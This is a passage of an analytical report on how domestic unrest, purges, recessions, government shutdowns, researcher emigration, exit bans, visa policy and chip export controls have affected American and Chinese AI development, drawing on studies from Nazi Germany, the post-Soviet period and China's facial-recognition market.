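The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity", set out in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), gives a reason to expect some governments to protect research even when the country is in trouble. New technology takes income and influence away from some people, and Taylor writes, in a passage that Georgia Tech reproduced, that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". A foreign threat weakens their position because the country then needs technology to arm itself or to earn foreign currency for essential imports. Taylor therefore expects innovation to be fastest where foreign threats outweigh domestic tensions.

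Taylor (2018), in *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, measures innovation by patents per head, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Between 1975 and 1995, countries under greater military threat tended to innovate faster. The fastest risers from 1970 to 2012 were Finland, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, all small states with larger or hostile neighbours. Taylor treats strikes, high inequality and a recent civil war as signs that domestic tension outweighs foreign threats, and dependence on imported food and energy and a recent history of foreign conflicts as signs that foreign threats dominate.

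Marshal Nie's defence of the bomb project during the famine fits the theory well, as does the American response to Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, when the American economy was in recession, but within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education.

The statistics are less convincing than the examples. Several of Taylor's fast-rising innovators also sent many students to American universities, and he treats such international networks as a major source of innovation. This makes it hard to separate the contribution of Taiwan's fear of China from that of its engineers with American doctorates. The theory also concerns national patent records over decades, so it can't predict what a laboratory will do in the six months after a riot.

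According to Taylor's account, a government that wants domestic quarrels to slow a rival's research would do better not to threaten that rival. For example, if the United States tightens export controls while China is in recession, the controls take away chips but also give Beijing a reason to prioritize AI over other spending.

### Protests and police cameras

The most direct evidence on unrest and AI comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local protests led police forces to buy facial-recognition systems, and whether those sales made the suppliers more innovative.

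They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They also collected nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. About 28,000 of the contracts were for public security. One, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

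Police contracts rose in the quarter after unrest, and the effect then faded. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies) was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in police contracts. Based on the averages that Beraja and colleagues publish, this works out to roughly 18 more incidents in a prefecture (a Chinese administrative district below the province) and 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

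A growing city might have both more protests and a larger police budget, without one causing the other. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has no obvious connection with police purchasing. They had an algorithm choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. They allowed the weather to matter more on days when protests were taking place elsewhere in China, since rain makes no difference on a day when nobody wants to protest. They then looked only at the unrest that these conditions predicted.

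The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, which may be too high. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, still slightly above the simple estimate. Bad weather could also affect purchases other than through unrest, for example if a flood led a city to buy cameras, but weather on its own did not predict purchases. The evidence that unrest caused the purchases is fairly strong.

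Facial recognition also seems to have helped the police. Weather that usually encouraged protests led to fewer of them in prefectures that had already bought more of these systems. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Police forces that had bought more facial recognition also hired fewer new officers afterwards.

The suppliers benefited too. Two years after winning its first police contract in a district with above-average unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of the products were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data and a steady income both helped. The companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting, though only 1% of them exported anything between 2014 and 2021. Companies without such contracts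 did not visibly suffer.

Unrest can increase spending on AI, at least in a state that fears protest and thinks AI can prevent it. The result is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because the researchers counted registered software products and describe most of them as minor inventions. A better camera system for shops counts the same as a major advance would. They also could not tell whether growth in facial recognition took engineers or money away from other kinds of AI, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in the field.

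Facial recognition and frontier language models also need different inputs. The police can provide the millions of labelled pictures of faces that a supplier uses to improve its facial-recognition system, but they have no chips or text to give the developer of a frontier language model. SenseTime and Megvii, two of the best-known facial-recognition companies of the 2010s, are not among the Chinese laboratories now closest to the frontier.

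The unrest in the study was also local and mostly small. The average prefecture had between two and three incidents a quarter, and the national government was never in danger. A revolt across many provinces could leave cities without money to buy anything.

### China's crackdown, lockdowns and purges

In November 2020, Chinese regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators, and he then stayed out of public view for nearly three months. Over the next two years, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects and removed the ride-hailing service Didi from app stores. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. The campaign was deliberate policy, but companies experienced it much like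 a purge because they didn't know which of them would be targeted next.

Work on large models continued. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced a language model with 1.75 trillion weights, more than any earlier model, although the number of weights is a poor guide to quality. That year the hedge fund High-Flyer was building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which its offshoot DeepSeek later used. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, soon after the campaign eased, and Alibaba became one of Moonshot's largest investors.

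The crackdown may still have done harm. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had a comparable product ready. Perhaps one would have if the country's richest technology companies had spent the previous two years investing instead of placating regulators. But Google had no such product on the market either, and it had faced no crackdown. Epoch AI's comparison of national frontiers begins in 2023, so it can't show whether the gap was different before the crackdown.

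Some people think the campaign helped AI, because it made games, tutoring and online lending less attractive to engineers and investors while the government kept praising chips and AI. It plausibly influenced individual careers, but it is hard to show that it helped the whole programme. The lasting harm is probably a loss of trust, because founders learned that the state could ruin a successful company within weeks. Xi Jinping was still reassuring entrepreneurs in February 2025, at a televised meeting that Ma attended.

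China's pandemic lockdowns severely disrupted daily work in 2022. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months that spring. In May, Beijing closed its schools and restaurant dining rooms and told many residents to work from home. Yet Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B, one of the strongest open models of its time, between 6 May and 3 July. Once a training run has started, a few engineers can monitor it remotely. Shanghai's chip factories kept running by having staff live on site. The lockdowns probably did more damage to hiring, deliveries and researchers' informal exchange of ideas, but nobody has measured that.

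The protests came in late November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down district of Ürümqi, in China's far west. Crowds in several cities and on dozens of campuses held up blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi to resign. Universities sent students home early. Police reportedly used phone records and facial recognition to find participants, much as *AI-tocracy* would predict. Within two weeks the government dropped most of its pandemic rules. If the protests affected AI research at all, they may well have helped it, because they hastened the end of the lockdowns.

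Xi's purge of the armed forces has lasted longer. Since 2023 he has removed two defence ministers, the leaders of the missile force and many senior generals, along with executives of the state companies that build missiles and munitions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks the arms trade, found that revenues at China's largest arms companies fell by 10% in 2024. It blamed corruption cases, which had led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. Revenues at Norinco, the main maker of land weapons, fell by 31%. Purges can slow a state-run industry by making officials afraid to approve contracts.

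The companies that build China's frontier models do not need military approval to start a training run. Recent political campaigns have had little visible effect on their daily work, apart from restrictions on some researchers' foreign travel. Military uses of AI are more exposed to such campaigns because the armed forces have to order and test them.

In 2022 investigators came closer to AI when they detained the head of the "Big Fund", the state's main investment fund for the chip industry, and several of his colleagues. Chip companies had good reason to fear a funding freeze, but the government replaced the managers and kept the policy. In May 2024 it set up a third round of the fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two rounds combined.

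### Would a recession take money away from AI?

China's property market began to collapse in 2021, and the developer Evergrande defaulted that December. Many families had paid for flats that developers never finished. Local governments depend on selling land to builders, and their income from those sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Venture capital investment fell by more than half over the same years.

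One can argue from this that a long slump would leave frontier AI short of money. A government worried about jobs first rescues banks and finishes abandoned flats, then turns to familiar kinds of construction that employ many people. A data centre employs few once it is finished. In July 2025 China began a hydroelectric project in Tibet at an announced cost of 1.2 trillion yuan, 20 times the size of the national AI fund it had set up that January. Private investors also become cautious, and cheap loans do little good when companies expect bad years and don't want to borrow.

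Surveillance sales also depend on local budgets. The prefectures that bought facial recognition after protests could afford it. Beraja and colleagues allowed for differences in local revenue, but their data end before the property slump, and unrest might lead to fewer purchases now that land income has fallen so far.

Taylor's counterargument is that a threatened government spends more on technology when times are bad. China's total spending on research and development rose from about 2.8 trillion yuan in 2021 to 3.6 trillion in 2024, during the slump. Large companies have also replaced some of the missing venture capital. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The shortage of venture capital barely affected DeepSeek, because its founder's hedge fund financed the company. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, raised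 money by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

So far the evidence favors the reply. The slump has changed who pays for Chinese AI more than it has reduced total spending. That change could still hurt AI development, because venture investors back many strange ideas in the hope that one succeeds, while an official who approves a loan after years of corruption trials may prefer the safest applicant. A state that spends more on AI also can't turn the money into progress if it can't buy enough chips.

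A more severe crisis could give a different result. China's official growth rate was still about 5% in 2024. Many economists think the true figure was lower, but the government could borrow easily. If it had to choose between paying pensions and subsidising laboratories, that would be a much harder test of the theory of creative insecurity.

A financial panic is the greater danger for the United States because its AI development depends on private investors. After the dot-com crash of 2000, American venture investment fell by about four-fifths in three years. A similar fall would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which can pay for research from its advertising profits. The federal government might step in for fear of falling behind China, as it did with the Soviet Union after Sputnik, but a divided Congress would have to approve the money, and the laboratories would already be cutting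 costs by then.

### Shutdowns and quarrels in Washington

American politics has disrupted the government more than the AI labs. Much of the federal government closed for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, because Congress failed to agree on a budget. It was the longest shutdown up to that time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it permanently cost the economy between $7 billion and $14 billion, a tiny share of a $30 trillion economy.

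AI companies kept releasing models during and shortly after the 2025 US government shutdown. Anthropic released a new model in the third week, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the day the shutdown ended, and Google released Gemini 3 six days later. The companies had been preparing these models for months, so the release dates are little evidence of how much research they did during the shutdown. But they had no obvious reason to slow down, because the federal government funds very little of their work.

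The shutdown hurt public science more. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, stopped awarding new grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of CAISI, sent most of its staff home. A shutdown therefore weakens the state's ability to test AI models more than it weakens companies' ability to build them.

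The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 could have done more damage. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that no company working with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic.

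Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Hegseth's wider threat was far more dangerous because Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed and cut Anthropic off, it would have lost most of its compute within weeks. Neither did, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures while the case continued. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two weeks later, although it must have trained most of that model before the dispute.

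A dispute over one contract threatened one of only three leading American laboratories. But Anthropic, unlike Jack Ma, could sue the government and win at least a pause. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, so the military lost little access to American AI.

### Unrest caused by AI

AI might itself cause instability if it takes people's jobs faster than they can find new ones. The best historical evidence comes from the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830, when English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, uses newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines, and finds that riots were much more likely there. To check that the machines were the cause, it also compares parishes by how well their soil suited wheat,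 since farmers mainly bought the machines where wheat grew well.

The rioters got many farmers to stop using their threshing machines for years, even though the government transported hundreds of workers to Australia. But they did not stop engineers from designing better machines.

Workers' protests against AI could slow its development. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained to the authorities that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their fares. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Neither dispute affected frontier research. A much larger wave of protest might, because laboratories that can't sell their models to employers will find it harder to pay for the next ones. In the United States, angry voters can also slow the industry by opposing local data centres.

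China's leaders have their own reason to worry about job losses from AI. Youth unemployment reached 21% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and changed how it calculated the rate. Officials could respond to AI-driven losses by restricting layoffs, which would slow the use of AI. They could also, or instead, buy more surveillance technology, which would bring new business to a different part of the industry.

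This kind of unrest would not necessarily favour the country that is ahead. People lose jobs when companies adopt AI, so the country where companies adopt it fastest could well face the anger first. That might be the United States, because it has the strongest models, or China, if Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares most about spreading AI through factories and offices.

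## How much does losing skilled staff slow a programme?

Most AI researchers in China and the United States have kept working through recent political crises. A crisis that drove them out could do more harm, because a programme can pay to replace a damaged building within a few years but can't quickly replace people with a decade of experience. The best evidence on this comes from Nazi Germany, whose universities lost many of their scientists in the 1930s and many of their buildings in the 1940s.

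### Dismissals and bombs in Germany

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university posts. More than 1,000 academics eventually lost their jobs. Some departments lost nobody, while others lost as many as 60% of their professors. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed parts of many universities. Which universities they hit was largely a matter of chance, since night crews often couldn't find their target city.

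Good departments attract good scientists, who then make them better, so in normal times it is hard to tell how much of a department's success comes from its people and how much from its facilities. To separate the two, Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared departments that lost scientists to dismissal or buildings to bombing with those that did not. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the 0.05 drop from losing 10% of its buildings.

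Waldinger (2012) reports in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970 they were producing more than one would have expected without the bombing, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer facilities. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

Waldinger estimates, as quoted in a Progress Forum post named after his article *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output of papers in top journals by about 33.5% between 1933 and 1980. Bombing reduced output in the departments it hit by about 5.7% between 1944 and 1980. A 2013 working paper gives the same percentages, so the estimates seem to have changed little between versions. Waldinger concludes that the dismissals did about nine times as much damage as the bombs,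 although he counts the dismissals' effects over 11 more years.

The government had dismissed some of its best scientists. The table shows what share of each field they made up and how much of its work before 1933 they had done. The figures are from the same post.

| Field | Share of scientists | Share of top-journal papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
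| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

But the work these people did elsewhere explains only a small part of the loss. They published 1,181 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, while the departments they left published 9,576 fewer than Waldinger would have expected. The established colleagues who stayed behind did not become measurably less productive.

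Most of the long-term damage came from worse hiring. When a department loses good scientists, and above all its stars, the quality of its new recruits "collapses and does not recover", Waldinger says in Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*. He suggests that the department may no longer be able to recognise good candidates, or that good candidates may no longer want to come. Losing a scientist from the top 5% reduced output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, several times the effect of losing an average one.

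The loss of professors also harmed students. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied doctoral students in mathematics, a field that lost about 18% of its professors in 1933 and 1934. When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

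The 33.5% figure may overstate Germany's overall loss. Waldinger compares departments, and a promising chemist who avoided a depleted department might have joined one that had kept its staff. That would widen the gap between the two departments even though Germany kept the chemist.

### Does the result hold when equipment is expensive?

Waldinger warned in 2012 that it was unclear how far his findings applied to the present, because science had come to rely much more on costly equipment such as particle accelerators. When a British raid severely damaged the University of Cologne's institute of applied physics, the claim for all the damage came to little more than $800,000 in 2011 money, whereas a large AI data centre costs billions.

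In a newer study, *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) find that losing equipment can do lasting harm. They identified about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, and matched 244 heads of affected laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After an accident, the laboratory heads published 16% fewer papers on average, and they had not recovered 20 years later.

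The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, for example, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered after about two years, much like the bombed departments Waldinger studied. Some in very old laboratories became more productive than before, presumably because the replacements were better.

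A laboratory can buy chips, and most of what it builds for itself is software, data and records of past experiments, which it can back up in another city. An American laboratory that lost a data centre would therefore probably recover like a bombed department, once it could rent or buy enough chips. Chinese laboratories can't freely buy the best chips, so a similar loss could hold them back for longer.

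### From departments to AI laboratories

The largest effects Waldinger found took decades to build up, while the present gap between American and Chinese models is six or seven months. For AI, the more urgent question is how much work a laboratory loses before it can replace the people who left.

Suppose 15% of a laboratory's researchers leave and it needs a year to replace them. If they were as productive as their colleagues, the laboratory works 15% slower for 12 months, a delay of 1.8 months. If they produced 60% of its progress, roughly the German physicists' share of citations, the delay is 7.2 months, about as long as the whole gap. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because citations reflect past discoveries and the remaining staff would take over some of the work. A laboratory short of chips also has more ideas than it can test, so it might lose some researchers without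 running fewer experiments.

OpenAI's early history suggests that a frontier laboratory can survive the loss of senior people. Around the beginning of 2021, Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with about ten colleagues to found Anthropic. They included the first author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it was the leading model when it came out in March 2023. It might have come out sooner if nobody had left. The United States lost little from the departures, since the people who left were still working on frontier AI in the same country.

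A national programme loses more when its researchers go abroad or leave the field than when they change employers within the country. Those who go to a rival also bring knowledge of which experiments failed, which can save the rival months of work.

### When Soviet scientists lost their pay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, inflation destroyed the value of scientists' salaries, and the state stopped paying for much of their research. Russia had nearly a million researchers in 1990 and about half as many by 1995. Most of those who left science stayed in the country and took other jobs, so counting only emigrants would miss most of the loss.

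In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), the economist Ina Ganguli studied a programme, funded by the financier George Soros, that gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists, roughly a year's pay for many of them. Scientists needed at least three recent papers in leading journals to qualify, so Ganguli could compare those just above that threshold with those just below it, who were otherwise similar. For scientists near the threshold, a grant more than doubled their publications and made them more likely to stay in science. These effects lasted for years.

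Such a small grant could have made that much difference only because ordinary pay had collapsed, and the result is weak evidence about stars with offers from abroad. AI researchers would certainly cost more to keep. Still, paying a thousand leading researchers an extra million dollars each would cost China a billion dollars a year, about 2% of its latest chip fund. A government that acted early could probably afford to prevent most of an exodus if the researchers were leaving for the money.

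More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians went abroad, about a tenth of those active, and roughly a third of them settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers made up for the lost work, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total. The number of mathematics jobs at American universities was limited, as was the space in journals.

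Borjas and Doran also studied the mathematicians who stayed behind, in *Which Peers Matter?* (2015). Those who lost a distinguished co-author produced less, but those whose competitors left tended to do better. Large teams build AI models together, so team members depend on each other more like co-authors than competitors. Losing a few important people is therefore more worrying for an AI laboratory than it was for the average Soviet mathematics department.

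Western governments paid for separate programmes to employ Soviet weapons scientists, because they feared that other states would hire them.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia lost skilled people again after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That December its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry, were abroad and that most of them still worked for Russian companies. He had reason to play down the loss. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2023) found a loss of similar size using the public profiles of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1% of the Russians listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of programmers in similar countries nearby. Another 13.2% of the Russians had hidden their location. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed and had worked with more people.

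The government tried to keep the rest with cheap mortgages, tax relief for their employers and exemptions from military service. It could do less to keep companies. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, published one of the biggest open language models of the time in June 2022. Two years later its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept several ventures outside Russia. They became Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out computing power for AI and employs many former Yandex engineers.

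Russian companies have continued to release models, but none has come near the top of the international rankings. In early 2025 Yandex said it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's open model Qwen. The state-controlled bank Sber says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch.

Russia also lost its legal supply of advanced chips and most of its foreign investors in 2022, and it had not been at the frontier before, so the exodus may not explain all of this. The case does show how a country that has lost many engineers can use another country's open model to stay in the field, though some distance behind the leaders.

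Ukraine suffered far more. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that 22% of its top universities had been physically damaged and that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing under a foreign affiliation. These numbers seem small for a country under invasion. Papers take months or years to appear, so some of those counted must describe work from before the war. Ukraine also barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, which presumably kept many scientists at home.

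### Who moves between China and the United States

Chinese researchers are important to both the American and Chinese AI programmes. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. For the 2019 conference, the shares were 11% working in China and 59% in the United States.

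Much of that change probably comes from young researchers who never leave China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Chinese researchers already established in America seldom go back. Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

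Very few foreign AI researchers move to China. On 6 October 2026 the New York Times published a report on this by Zeyi Yang, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). According to its summary, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had "made the opposite journey". The most natural reading is that this compares Chinese researchers in the United States with American researchers in China. If so, the ratio counts people living abroad in 2025, whenever they moved, and excludes Chinese researchers who have returned home, so it doesn't mean that 30 people leave China for each one who arrives.

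The ratio suggests that China would struggle to replace lost researchers with Americans. It depends on training its own researchers and persuading some of those abroad to return. A few who returned have been very important. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then went back to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. In 2025 Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Another researcher with the same name left Anthropic that year, partly because he objected to its statements about China, but he joined Google DeepMind rather than a Chinese company.

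### China's exit restrictions

Beijing has been tightening its control over skilled AI staff in stages. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* reports that in March 2025 Beijing advised AI executives not to visit the United States, where they might reveal secrets or receive job offers. Some engineers at private companies already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, although they did not always need permission.

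In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended travel restrictions to some leading AI staff at private companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the report, names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Chinese state companies have long held senior executives' passports, but such limits are unusual in private business. Officials choose founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people they have chosen.

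The Chinese government has restricted AI founders even after they moved their company abroad. Two Chinese founders started Manus, an AI company, in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The government demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during its investigation.

New rules in September 2026 widened the Chinese authorities' powers, letting them stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving the country if their departure would threaten "industrial and technological security" (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). The rules are aimed at people in AI, batteries and rare earths. Prior also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek asked some staff to surrender their passports.

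The restrictions are weak evidence that China's AI programme is in trouble, and they do not necessarily mean that researchers are fleeing. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Prior quotes, sees the controls on people and money together as a sign that Beijing is deeply worried about the economy. Bloomberg's sources instead stressed the fear of technology leaks, and a confident government could impose the same rules for that reason alone.

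An exit ban keeps people in the country only as long as the state enforces it. The Soviet Union kept most of its mathematicians this way for decades, and they remained among the best in the world, but a tenth of them left within a few years of the borders opening. If China became too disorderly to enforce its bans, people who would otherwise have left gradually might leave within a few months.

The bans may also change the plans of people who are not yet on any list. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may decide to go abroad earlier in their careers. Researchers already in California have a new reason to stay, because if they move home they could be unable to leave again. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects the limits on skilled workers to do China more harm than the limits on money. She told the German broadcaster DW that a process engineer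 who cannot board a plane is not easily replaced.

Keeping people in the country doesn't guarantee good work either. If Hymans is right that scientists do exacting work well only when their superiors respect their judgement, taking away their passports could make their work worse. But many Chinese researchers have families and good jobs at home and don't want to leave, so a travel ban may hardly affect them.

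Nobody has yet measured whether the travel restrictions have changed how many researchers leave China or return. For the next year or two the restrictions probably help China, because they keep experienced people who would be hard to replace now. Over five or ten years, that benefit could well be outweighed by the loss of researchers who decide not to return from abroad. Yang Zhilin, for example, might not have returned to found Moonshot AI if he had expected to need official permission for every trip abroad.

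### American visas and research money

American laboratories attract foreign researchers easily, but the US government has been making it harder for them to come. According to MacroPolo, slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China than in the United States.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee is small for a frontier laboratory, where the most sought-after researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. It also does not apply to foreign students already in the country who switch to the H-1B. Universities and start-ups hiring from abroad will find the fee much harder to pay.

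Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that multinational companies responded to limits on H-1B visas by hiring more people at their foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China. The American programme loses rather little when an engineer works for an American company in Toronto, but Chinese companies can more easily recruit an engineer who works for one in Shanghai.

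Fear can drive people away even when they have a visa. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics of Chinese descent. Many of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the campaign in 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Departures did rise after 2018, and about two-thirds of the scientists who left in 2021 went to China, but far more stayed in the United States than left.

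The same caution applies to reactions to recent cuts in US research funding. In early 2025 the government cancelled many research grants, and three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 people who answered a poll by the journal Nature said they were considering leaving the country. Upset people are more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider leaving may never do so. The White House also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress kept most of the money.

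None of this is likely to slow OpenAI, Anthropic or Google much in the next year, because they already have their staff and pay for their own research. The damage would come later, when there are fewer foreign graduates to hire. The number of new foreign students at American universities fell by 17% in the autumn of 2025, according to the Institute of International Education. A doctorate takes about five years, so most of the effect on these companies would come around 2030.

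China gains from American restrictions only if the people affected go to China. It has been offering foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants, but its rules on leaving the country make the offer less attractive to Chinese researchers in America, who are the most likely to accept it.

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known case of a country giving its rival an expert is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who came to the United States in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured German rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and he lost his security clearance.

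Qian denied the accusation and decided to go back to China, but the US government stopped him. It held him for two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, hoping his knowledge of secret work would become outdated. It let him go in 1955, at about the time China freed 11 captured American airmen. The next year he became head of China's new missile institute. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory.

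It is hard to say how much sooner China had missiles because of Qian Xuesen. The Soviet Union supplied a complete rocket and instructors in the late 1950s, and thousands of other engineers worked on the project. Iris Chang's biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) stresses Qian's work as an organiser and teacher at least as much as his technical knowledge. If she is right, five years of confinement could do little to reduce his value to China, since those skills go out of date more slowly than secrets.

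The German dismissals had a similar effect on a larger scale. Patenting rose by 31% in the American fields of chemistry that refugees from Germany had entered, according to a study by Petra Moser, Waldinger and a colleague that Clarivate describes. The refugees seem to have attracted new people to their fields. Soviet mathematicians did much less for American mathematics, where jobs were scarce. How much AI researchers who changed countries would add to their new country's programme probably depends on how many spare chips it has. The United States has far more computing power than China, so it could put the newcomers to work more easily.

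Losing Qian hardly hurt the American rocket programme, which had many other engineers, including the Germans he had questioned. China had almost nobody with his experience. An expert can be much more valuable to a small programme than to the large one that drives him out. China's AI programme is far bigger than its missile institute was in 1956 and already has many good researchers, so no single returning researcher would change it as much as Qian changed Chinese rocketry. But a few dozen people who know how the leading American laboratories train their models could still save the programme months.

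## How far have export controls slowed Chinese AI?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and since October 2022 the United States has been trying to keep the best chips out of China. The resulting shortage is the only large shock to a frontier AI programme that outsiders have been able to follow for several years. It comes from abroad, but China's own failings have made it worse.

### Four years of changing rules

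The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy its A100, then the standard chip for training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, then banned exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on calculating speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia made two new chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the American versions but exchanged data more slowly. BIS banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 has about 15% of the calculating power of Nvidia's H200, but its fast memory makes it good for running trained models.

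The table gives estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. The last column converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak calculating speed.

| Period of legal sale | Chip | Number bought by China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
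| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

More than four-fifths of the computing power that China bought legally from American companies arrived after the first ban. Demand was growing quickly, and each rule still allowed the sale of some chips worth buying.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then Beijing was becoming more reluctant about the sales than Washington. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July over alleged back doors in the H20, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

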